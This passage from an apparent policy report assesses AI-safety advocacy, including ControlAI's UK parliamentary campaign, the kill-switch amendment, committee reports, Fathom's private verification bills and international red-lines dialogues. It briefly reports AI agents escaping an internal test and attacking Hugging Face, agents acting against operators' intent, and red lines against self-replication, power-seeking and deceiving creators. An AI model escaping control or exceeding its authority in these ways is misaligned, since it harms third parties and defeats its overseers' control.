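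The 48.5% rate cannot account for all 125 signatures. Even if each of the 160 meetings had been with a different member who had not yet signed, that rate would have produced only about 78. The other 47 or so members must have signed before a meeting or without one. Emails from the public explain a few of these signatures, but the evaluation does not break down the rest.

The rate also does not measure persuasion, because there is no control group. Members who accept an unfamiliar group's invitation to discuss extinction are probably more worried about AI than those who ignore it, and the rate excludes everyone who ignored it. Some might have signed after reading the statement without a briefing. One signatory, Viscount Camrose, is a former AI minister and would have known the subject well. ControlAI could have measured the effect of the briefings by sending only the statement to a random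 selection of members and offering the others a briefing as well.

Members who already wanted regulation may also have welcomed a statement to sign, in which case the meeting revealed their support rather than creating it.

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns:

| Campaign | Support counted | Time taken | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed the statement |
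| Zero Hour (climate and nature) | 246 parliamentarians | About 5.5 years | Backed a specific bill |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask (climate law) | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a parliamentary motion |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Endorsed broad principles |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 documented signatories | About 3 years | Signed open letters |
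| Results UK (global poverty) | More than 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign's pledge | 1,152 local councillors | About 2 months | Signed up online |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Made a voting pledge |

They concluded that ControlAI recruited parliamentarians at or near the fastest rate in the group, and with fewer resources. That conclusion depends on including peers and members of the devolved legislatures. Counting only MPs, ControlAI had about 46 (7% of the Commons), or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour recruited 192 MPs in five and a half years, also about 35 a year, with only one or two people working on Parliament. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, and the Big Ask averaged nearly 120 a year.

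Those campaigns had advantages that ControlAI lacked. The public already knew about climate change and Britain's membership of the EU. Polls showed 61% support for a referendum before the People's Pledge began, and Boris Johnson joined the campaign within ten days. On the other hand, a young campaign has an advantage when average rates are compared, because its most willing supporters usually sign first. ControlAI did well to recruit 46 MPs to such an unfamiliar cause, but on this measure it was not unusually fast.

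The Big Ask is a useful example of a campaign that led to a law. Eighteen months after it began, the government announced a climate change bill, which Parliament passed in 2008. By then, campaigners had got about 200,000 people to write to their MPs and built a coalition of more than 100 organisations. ControlAI's campaign reached eighteen months in mid-2026, and the government had still not announced a bill on frontier AI.

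### What supporters did in Parliament

The evaluation credits ControlAI with spearheading two House of Lords debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. A minister must respond to such debates, but the debates cannot change the law, and no government bill followed.

ControlAI's influence is easier to trace in an amendment it helped to draft. On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, defined as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.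 The minister would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment could have been the first law to define superintelligence.

The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and the bill then carried over into a new session. When an MP asked on 20 May whether the government would change the bill, a minister said it already covered data centres and that this would stay "under review", according to Westminster Brief. The bill had still not passed on 30 November, and the shutdown power has not become law. The government promised its own amendment that day, but it would only commit the government to reviewing whether the rules should cover government services.

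Sobel made a more ambitious proposal on 8 September. His Artificial Superintelligence Bill would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of superintelligent systems in the UK. He introduced it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law but does not guarantee the bill any more time. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that US lawmakers have also proposed a ban.

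Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of Sobel's bill. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats, the Scottish National Party and other parties, and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 to build "a coalition of the willing" behind an international agreement. Their letter contained an explicit request for a ban, which the campaign statement did not, so it is better evidence of how many parliamentarians support one.

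The government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The bill's second reading, when MPs would debate its general principles, was set for Friday 13 November. Without government support it had little chance of progressing, and it had not become law by early December. The letter's request for international action fared better. Later in September, Burnham told the UN General Assembly that Britain would use its G20 presidency to seek global rules.

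On 19 November Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, another signatory, led a Commons debate on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) had given the date as 26 October. Lake wanted binding rules on the most powerful systems and restrictions on superintelligence. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes the debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. MPs had discussed AI safety in December 2025 in Westminster Hall, a smaller room, where the minister began by talking about growth and new investment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Like the Lords debates, the November debate could not oblige the government to act.

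### Two committees call for legislation

Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six members from each House. The committee spent more than a year on its inquiry, holding ten evidence sessions and receiving over 70 written submissions. In its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, it called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI. It also wanted legal responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent harm. It said large developers currently have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

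Four of the committee's 12 members, including Sobel, are on ControlAI's list of supporters. But the report concentrates on discrimination, privacy and access to redress, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes and the profiling of prisoners. The report is therefore weak evidence that ControlAI influenced the committee, even though both want an AI bill. Because Sobel was involved in the amendment, the bill and the committee, these efforts are also less independent of each other than they look.

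The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee dealt with frontier models much more directly. It has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, and only one, Labour's Chris Bloore, is on ControlAI's list. It opened its inquiry on 13 October with evidence from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. The members then put this evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The AI Security Institute and senior officials appeared last.

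Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee praised the AI Security Institute but pointed out that it is not a regulator. The institute has to rely on companies to give it access to new models and tell it about incidents. If it thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, it cannot make the company act.

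The report identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and recommends ways to fill each of them. Its members thought no single law would be enough and that five approaches might be needed together:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a set of digital rights that gives people protection and redress;
- criminal penalties for using models to cause harm;
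- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

They asked the government for a strategy explaining how existing and new laws would fit together. In response to the objection that regulation would hold back growth, they cited estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy, but argued that people and businesses will not adopt systems they do not trust.

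Jurisdiction is the harder problem, since most of the leading developers are based in the United States and China. A British law could set conditions for companies that operate in the UK, but it could not stop someone abroad from training a dangerous model. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be particularly hard to control once a foreign company had released them. The committee is therefore also collecting evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention in 2027.

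### What the government accepted

During the autumn, ministers had avoided committing to a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Three days later, in *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), he told Parliament that AI agents had repeatedly taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. He also cited tests by the AI Security Institute, which found that the length of the cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024.

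The government took a practical step when it announced a team to respond to such incidents, but this created no new duties for developers. On 23 September Narayan told Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the business committee, that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A bill therefore remained possible, but he did not promise one. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported in October that the government was struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

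On 30 November, Burnham warned the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the select committee chairs, that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. He wanted countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, based on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and the use of AI for good. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

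Burnham's proposals correspond to some of the gaps that the business committee identified 12 days earlier. The table compares the committee's list with what Burnham told MPs and the announcement in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

| Gap identified by the committee | Closest proposal from Burnham |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm and risk | The AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion |
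| No legal power to obtain access to models | The institute will offer to evaluate companies' models |
| No independent verification of safety claims | Independent experts should be able to check developers, possibly from inside the companies |
| Weak controls on training, containment and internal use | People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in |
| No evidence of safety required before release | None |
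| No mandatory incident reporting | Developers should report incidents quickly |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | None beyond the general principle of human control |
| Weak safeguards for releases that cannot be reversed | Developers should keep AI out of the hands of bad actors |
| Inadequate liability and redress | None |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | None |

Burnham and the committee broadly agreed about what developers should do, but the committee wanted to be able to compel them. A company could ignore every proposal in the right-hand column without breaking British law. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require organisations such as energy suppliers and data centres to report serious attacks on essential services within 24 hours, but this is not a general requirement for AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models.

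Burnham did not announce the AI bill that the human rights committee wanted. He told MPs that his four principles should be "the start of a conversation about global guardrails", according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). That is a looser commitment than the binding regulation Labour promised in 2024.

### Who or what moved Burnham?

Burnham's principles "echo a lot of the principles" in the business committee's report, Byrne told him. The timing and overlap make some influence plausible. But openness, outside checks and incident reporting had already appeared in the EU's code and in the advice of California's experts, so Burnham's advisers could have found them elsewhere. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham credited a letter from the AI Security Institute and conversations with AI companies and other leaders.

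The institute had written to Burnham the day before. Its leaders said there was evidence that companies' use of AI to build their next models was speeding up development, although they were highly uncertain about how far this would go. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). Because this warning came from the government's own specialists, who test the models, it probably carried more weight with Burnham than a list of signatures.

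Recent cyberattacks made the warning more persuasive. Burnham said the speed and nature of an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI. Organisations had also reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. ControlAI had been warning parliamentarians about AI systems escaping human control for more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026 made the danger easier to imagine.

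The change of prime minister is hard to separate from those incidents because both came in July 2026. Burnham's government quickly gave AI more prominence by promoting Narayan, a junior minister working on AI, on 20 July and giving him the right to attend Cabinet. A new leader can revise a policy without admitting a mistake, and Burnham also inherited a G20 presidency that gave him a reason to seek an international role. ControlAI had gathered well over 100 signatures before July, but these were not enough on their own to change the government's position on a frontier AI bill.

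Companies had far more access to ministers than campaigners did. Using official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department then responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered others by 8.7 to one. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry representatives combined.

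ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers and peers, so the comparison partly reflects its strategy. The figures also leave out private contacts and meetings with ministers' political advisers, and a meeting does not prove that a company got what it wanted. People also sometimes move between government and AI companies. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Onwurah complained that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic. He intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, including on AI. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest.

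In November, however, the industry's access may have helped the case for regulation. Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days before the hearing, and told MPs that some people in the leading companies thought intervention was necessary. Companies can accept broad international principles more easily than a British regulator with the power to stop a model, so their support for intervention may not extend to what the committees want. Burnham may also have chosen principles because he needs something other governments will sign.

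Cross-party pressure probably influenced the timing of Burnham's statement less than the institute's warning and the recent attacks did, but it may have made it easier for the government to legislate. By November, Parliament had draft laws, a detailed list of gaps and a group of members from several parties who would object if the government did nothing. Ministers could use that work if they decided to legislate, but they have not yet adopted any of ControlAI's texts.

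The Manchester Compact will be difficult to agree. President Trump told a UN meeting in September that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, hours before Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" there, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. The United States and China both belong to the G20, which works by consensus. An agreement that included them would cover the countries where most frontier developers are based, but either could insist on weaker wording. If the compact is voluntary, like the Bletchley declaration, British ministers will still need a domestic law to compel developers to do anything. The government's reply to the business committee, due in January 2027 under the two-month convention, should show whether ministers intend to propose one.

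## Closed workshops and dialogues between scientists

Some organisers promise participants that nobody will quote them by name without permission, hoping they will speak more frankly. The Ashby Workshops make this promise to Americans from politics, business and research, and the Athens Roundtable makes it to specialists from many countries. ControlAI, by contrast, publishes the name of every parliamentarian who signs its statement. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who publish their shared conclusions in a statement.

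Fathom, the US nonprofit behind the Ashby Workshops, sponsored a California bill on independent checking of AI systems that became law in September 2026. This is the clearest link between these meetings and a law, but it is much harder to show that the workshops themselves shaped the bill.

### What privacy allows and what it hides

The Ashby Workshops and the closed sessions of the Athens Roundtable follow the Chatham House Rule, so participants must not reveal who said what. This lets an official admit that a policy is failing, or a company employee describe a danger the company has not announced. A politician can try out a concession without having to defend it to colleagues the next day.

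In 2026, national security specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appeared together on an Ashby panel. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2026) describes this joint appearance as rare. The panelists agreed that even the people building AI systems struggle to convey the pace of change to policymakers and the public. One speaker, whom Fathom quotes anonymously with permission, wanted outsiders to understand "how crazy fast this feels".

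The same rule hides who proposed an idea and what interest they had in it. A proposal to limit lawsuits against AI developers deserves more scrutiny if it comes from a developer than from a lawyer for injured people, but readers of a summary cannot tell which of them made it. The organiser writes the summary and may give more space to ideas it already favours. Researchers also cannot tell whether anyone changed their mind.

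Organisers could fix part of this without naming anyone. The Future Society, the nonprofit that runs the Athens Roundtable, transcribed its closed sessions, removed the names and analysed the text with the help of software, according to its *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*. Publishing such transcripts would let outsiders compare a summary with the discussion. An anonymous poll before and after each workshop would show how many participants changed their views.

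### The Ashby Workshops

In January 2025 Fathom brought 180 people from government, business, universities and civil society to Middleburg, Virginia. Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops* (2025) reports particularly strong agreement that the United States must lead the world in AI and that the public needs to understand it better. Both points are easy to accept because neither commits a developer to anything. But many guests, perhaps most, also wanted safeguards and testing requirements in place before the most extreme risks appeared.

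Participants disagreed about whether to recruit skilled workers from abroad first or train more Americans, and about whether the government should direct private companies as it has in past national crises. Several groups favoured strong liability when AI systems malfunction and cause harm. One speaker said AI policy was already an "over-convened space".

The 2026 workshops lasted three days and included religious leaders, labour advocates, policymakers and technologists. Two officials who had worked on AI in the White House, one under Biden and one under Trump, saw the stakes similarly but differed over how much risk to accept. One thought the evidence of continued AI progress justified early action, such as export controls, while the other wanted policy to stay flexible because the technology could develop in several directions. Their underlying disagreement was over whether America gains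 more by controlling AI capabilities or by spreading them. Fathom does not say which official held which view, so readers cannot tell whether the split followed party lines.

Much of the programme consisted of exercises, including one in which participants acted out negotiations over AI between the United States and China. They concluded that the best time for the United States to negotiate may be when it is ahead, because China then has the most to gain from talks. They also found that the American side had to agree internally on what it wanted before it could negotiate with China. How far these lessons apply to real talks depends on how realistically the people playing China behaved.

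Another group had to respond to a scenario in which AI could replace every job by 2030. They came with ideas such as unemployment insurance and retraining, but by the end they were asking why people should take part in the economy at all. Participants in a workshop on children's safety designed an independent body that would rate AI products and have access to companies' private data. They then concluded that no rating system would anticipate the most dangerous conversations children will have with AI.

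Fathom's recommendations from the 2026 meeting include building a system of independent verification organisations. Fathom was already promoting that idea, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the participants proposed it or even that most of them supported it.

Philanthropists fund Fathom, which says it takes no donations from corporations, including AI developers. Fathom does not name the philanthropists in that statement. Refusing corporate money removes one conflict of interest, but Fathom had another when it began promoting its proposal in California, because it hoped to become one of the verifiers.

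### How private verification would work

An independent verification organisation is a private body that a government approves to check the safety of AI systems. In Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, the government sets safety goals, the verifiers work out how to measure them, and developers choose whether to apply. Supporters argue that specialists can update a test much faster than legislators can amend a law. A developer that passes gets a seal of approval and, in most versions, some protection in court.

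An Ohio bill sets out this arrangement in detail. According to *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis* (Maisva, 2026), the state's attorney general would license each verifier to check for particular risks. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, define an acceptable level of each risk, and explain how it would measure the risk and what developers must do about it. Once licensed, the verifier would keep monitoring the systems it approved, and withdraw approval if a developer failed to make the corrections it ordered. If an approved system caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was licensed to prevent, the attorney general would have to revoke the verifier's licence.

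Suppose an AI system controls a delivery robot that injures a pedestrian. In an ordinary negligence case, the pedestrian would have to show that, more likely than not, the developer was careless and this caused the injury. Under the Ohio bill, if a verifier had approved the system for that type of risk, the court would presume that the developer was not liable. To overcome that presumption, the pedestrian would need "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that the developer had committed one of the acts the bill lists and that this had caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, hiding a known risk from the verifier and ignoring the verifier's corrections, but not ordinary carelessness.

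### The objections to legal protection

California's SB 813 originally went further. Its March 2025 version would have made certification a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except where the misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the system's developer.

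The analysis raises two main objections. First, immunity would weaken the threat of lawsuits, which gives companies a reason to keep looking for dangers after a product has passed its tests. It would also discourage them from looking, since knowing about a fault could make the resulting harm seem intentional. Second, verifiers would compete for customers, who might prefer whichever verifier set the lowest standard.

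The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, said that courts can already consider whether a company followed a good safety standard, so special protection would matter most when the standard was poor. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute objected to giving the state's regulatory authority to private bodies, and doubted that anyone except Fathom could qualify. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, could qualify.

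Supporters, including a group of academics, replied that the technology was changing too fast for conventional regulation and that companies needed a reason to submit to outside checks. The Ohio version addresses part of the criticism, because a developer that misled its verifier could lose its protection. It does less to stop verifiers from competing for customers by being lenient. The threat of losing a licence should discourage lax testing, but a rare disaster might not happen until long after a lenient verifier had attracted customers.

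Two industry groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, also opposed the 2025 bill despite the protection it offered, partly because they thought it would shut companies out of the bodies that set the standards.

### What happened to the state bills

Four states have considered versions of the proposal:

| State | Progress | What verification would do in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Licensing bill became a study, enacted in April 2026 | Nothing yet |
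| Connecticut | Legislature approved a pilot in May 2026 | Support a verified company's case |
| Ohio | Still in a House committee at the end of May 2026 | Create a presumption against liability |
| California | Governor signed the bill in September 2026 | Count as evidence without settling the case |

Senator Angelia Williams Graves introduced Virginia's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) in January to create licensed verifiers, but the version that passed only requires a legislative commission to evaluate the idea. It passed 84 to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other, according to Fathom (2026), so the votes show support only for studying private verification.

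Connecticut's pilot may provide the first real evidence. According to Fathom, the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verifiers, and a University of Connecticut research institute will evaluate the results and recommend whether to make the programme permanent. In Ohio, Fathom testified for the bill at a hearing in March 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628*. The state's budget analysts expected the bill to affect very few lawsuits in the near term.

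California's bill changed the most. In April 2025 its author, the Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care. By June 2026 he had also dropped the presumption and proposed a seven-member state commission to write safety standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the amendment that replaced this proposal in July, under which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do much the same.

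Legislators later removed the commission as well. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for approving verifiers. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Developers do not have to hire a verifier. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. The Assembly passed this version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and no senator voted against it.

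The law, SB 813, is weaker than what Fathom now says it wants. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (June 2026), Fathom argued that checks for catastrophic risks should be compulsory and that voluntary checks are appropriate for harms to people and property. It also wanted verifiers to test models directly, as crash tests do with cars. SB 813 calls for verifiers who can assess a model's risks, but it defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

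In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed a law requiring major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Newsom signed SB 813's companion bill, AB 1405, the same day. It creates a state register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence.

### How much of this was Fathom's doing?

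The legislature's analyses name Fathom as the sponsor of SB 813, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) also lists it as the source. But this is only evidence that an advocacy group promoted a bill, which Fathom could have done without holding any workshops. The 2025 workshops also produced some support for strong liability, while the bill introduced soon afterwards would have removed most of that liability.

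When Newsom signed the bill, McNerney credited the governor's expert panel, which produced the 2025 California report. The announcement from McNerney's office, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, does not mention Fathom. The panel had called outside evaluation essential, so it could have strengthened the case for the bill even if Fathom supplied the particular design.

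The idea also reached Congress under the same name in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would have had the federal government license "independent verification organisations" for frontier models. Six months earlier, a working group organised by Fathom had briefed congressional staff, with seven committees represented. Fathom's *Innovation and the AI Assurance Marketplace* claims that the session strengthened Congress's understanding, but doesn't measure what staff knew before or afterwards. The shared name is good evidence that the federal drafters knew of the proposal, but it doesn't show whether they learned of it from the briefing, the workshops or the California bill.

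Fathom claims more broadly that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are converging on independent verification. The companies support some form of outside evaluation, but Fathom acknowledges that OpenAI would let developers choose their own auditors. Anthropic's position is poor evidence of Fathom's influence, because Anthropic was already arguing for third-party testing in March 2024, before the first of these bills.

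### The Athens Roundtable on serious incidents

The Future Society held the seventh Athens Roundtable in London on 4 December 2025 with the OECD and UNESCO. About 140 people attended, and the speakers included a UN under-secretary-general, an adviser from the EU's AI Office and a policy specialist from Anthropic, according to The Future Society's *Facing the Stakes of AI Together* (2026). The morning panels had named speakers. In the afternoon, invited experts split into two closed sessions, one on AI incidents and one on red lines.

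Earlier events had largely determined these subjects. In September The Future Society had helped present a Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. In November, with an OECD network, it helped run an expert workshop in Paris on AI incidents. This sequence let each meeting build on the previous one, but it also means the topics reflect the organiser's priorities more than the participants'.

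The incident session brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including staff of frontier AI companies and national AI safety institutes. They were asked what governments, companies and civil society need in order to spot serious incidents, stop them from escalating and respond when prevention fails. Their main concerns and the resulting proposals were:

| Concern | Proposal |
|---|---|
| People define "incident" differently | A broad legal definition, with compulsory reports of severe incidents and voluntary reports of near-misses |
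| Regulators find out too late | National incident databases, monitoring after release and protection for staff who warn of foreseeable harm |
| Dangerous behaviour may first appear inside a company | Confidential records of internal use and pre-release tests, open to regulators |
| Companies have not practised their response plans | Regular drills, and emergency powers with defined triggers |
| Safety institutes have expertise but cannot enforce rules | Formal channels between the institutes and regulators |
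| Companies fear the consequences of disclosure | Exemptions from competition law for sharing safety information |

The session also produced ideas borrowed from other industries. Like chemical plants, frontier companies would adopt a major accident prevention policy that lists the catastrophes that could occur and how the company will prevent them. They would also install "circuit breakers" that halt a system when it crosses a set risk threshold, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices move too sharply.

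The Future Society states that these proposals attracted notable support but were not a consensus. Participants disagreed on one important question, whether companies should have to plan for plausible incidents before releasing a system. Some wanted this requirement, while others thought such duties were speculative, burdensome and hard to sustain politically. The Future Society sided with the first group in its recommendations, so its position on this question does not represent the view of all 36 experts.

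Some of the advice looked prescient by the following summer. OpenAI agents had escaped during an internal test and attacked Hugging Face, and California's reporting law did not cover the incident. The proposal to give regulators records of internal use and testing is a good one because it directly addresses that gap, but this does not show that anyone in government acted on it.

Similarities to existing law are not evidence that a meeting influenced it either. The EU's code and SB 53 already required incident reports before the London roundtable, and one of the roundtable's speakers, Nathan Calvin, worked for a group that had co-sponsored SB 53, so ideas seem to have passed from the laws to the roundtable.

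### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call asked governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. At the Athens Roundtable, participants discussed five groups of risks that such red lines might cover: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; lethal autonomous weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; AI control of critical infrastructure; and large-scale manipulation.

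These bans differ in how easily a regulator could enforce them. Inspectors could check whether an operator has let AI run a power grid without human control, but a ban on large-scale manipulation needs a definition that separates it from advertising and political campaigning. The Future Society argues that incident reports can show where a limit is needed and whether a system is approaching it. This works best for harms that occur often at a small scale. For a catastrophe with no smaller precedent, governments would have to set the limit before they had any incidents to learn from.

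At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, Secretary-General Guterres named red lines among his priorities, but the co-chairs left them out of their areas of convergence. The Dialogue could not have adopted the whole list of red lines because its mandate excludes military AI, including autonomous weapons. Campaigners and scientists had promoted red lines before the Global Call.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

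Chinese and Western scientists had proposed red lines more than a year before the Global Call. The Safe AI Forum organises their meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Participants have included Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, a leading computer scientist, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, from China. They first met in England in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024.

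The Beijing statement set out the red lines. According to Gardels, in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, it would prohibit developing AI systems that can:

- copy or improve themselves autonomously;
- seek power;
- deceive their creators;
- help people build weapons of mass destruction;
- conduct cyberattacks.

In Venice the scientists proposed a "safety assurance framework" to enforce these limits. Governments would first set early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to crossing a red line. Models below the thresholds would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above them would have to submit a safety case, a documented argument that the system's design keeps the probability of harm low. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it. Monitoring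 would continue after release, and automatic checks would shut the model down if it operated outside the conditions the safety case assumed.

The scientists presented the framework as building on voluntary commitments like those companies made in Seoul. The main change is that a developer would have to satisfy its national authorities instead of judging itself, and outside auditors would have enough access to staff, systems and records to check its claims.

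The other Venice proposals were more ambitious. An international body would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopted minimum measures, such as registering advanced models. It could eventually enforce common standards by making market access conditional on compliance. The scientists also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, which would grow to a third of what the world spends on AI research and development. Some of this money would pay for ways to check another country's claims without exposing its secrets, such as mechanisms built into AI chips. Without such methods, neither the United States nor China could be confident that the other was keeping an agreement.

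The Beijing meeting had already produced a consensus statement on red lines before scientists met in Venice. Gardels calls Venice the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good, which may be true of its detailed recommendations. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in presenting it as important. The Venice agreement is still notable because scientists from rival countries signed specific restrictions, though they did not represent their governments and may not have been typical of their colleagues.

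There is little evidence that the scientists' dialogues influenced official talks between the United States and China. In November 2024, soon after the Venice meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The presidents and the scientists both wanted to keep people in control, but the presidents' commitment concerned military command, while the Beijing red lines concerned what AI systems should be able to do. The commitment did not include thresholds, safety cases or inspections, and nuclear powers had their own reasons to make it.

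Supporters of the dialogues compare them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons from 1957 onwards. Gardels credits Pugwash with helping to achieve several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. That treaty came six years after the first conference, so the AI dialogues could still prove useful even if their proposals take years to appear in an agreement. But private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments held most nuclear weapons and could limit them by treaty. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore also need domestic laws binding those companies.

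## Studies that test whether engagement changes what lawmakers do

The organisers of these meetings rarely checked whether politicians' views had changed by the end. Political scientists have studied parts of this question using experiments on US state legislators and records of bills going back to 1973. The experiments are best at separating the effect of engagement from the existing willingness of people who choose to attend, while the bill records are closer to actual lawmaking. None of these studies traces the effect of a frontier AI briefing through to a law.

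### Emails to every state legislator

In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email the offices of all US state legislators, about 7,300 people. The emails linked to further material and invited the legislators to a webinar on AI that December. The researchers randomly varied how the emails tried to win attention (Schiff and Schiff, 2023, *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*). Some legislators received a story, others received expert information, and a control group received only background about the think tank. The researchers also varied whether the email stressed technological competition or ethics, which made six versions. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

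Because the groups were randomly assigned, they should have been alike in party, seniority and prior interest in AI, so the emails probably caused any large difference in their responses. The researchers measured engagement by whether an office clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. Legislators in both parties were also as interested in ethics as in economic competition (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*).

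These percentages are relative to the control group, so they can represent a small number of people. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three types of email went to 2,400 offices and that 5% of the control group (120 offices) responded. A 34% increase would mean about 161 responses to the stories, or 41 more. If one in ten of those 41 offices later co-sponsored an AI bill, the stories would have produced about four co-sponsors nationwide. Researchers could not distinguish so few from ordinary variation between the groups.

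Clicking on a link is also very different from adopting a policy. It takes seconds, it isn't public, and a staff member may do it. A legislator may attend a webinar to prepare arguments against regulation. Sponsoring a bill is public and may annoy colleagues or donors, and the bill still needs a majority to pass. Everyone in the experiment received an email and the webinar invitation, so the results show what to put in a message, but not whether contacting legislators or holding a webinar changes their decisions.

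The results are more useful for deciding whom to approach. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged more, as did legislators in states that had not yet passed AI laws. Organisers who invite everyone will therefore tend to miss the legislatures with the fewest resources, which may need outside information most.

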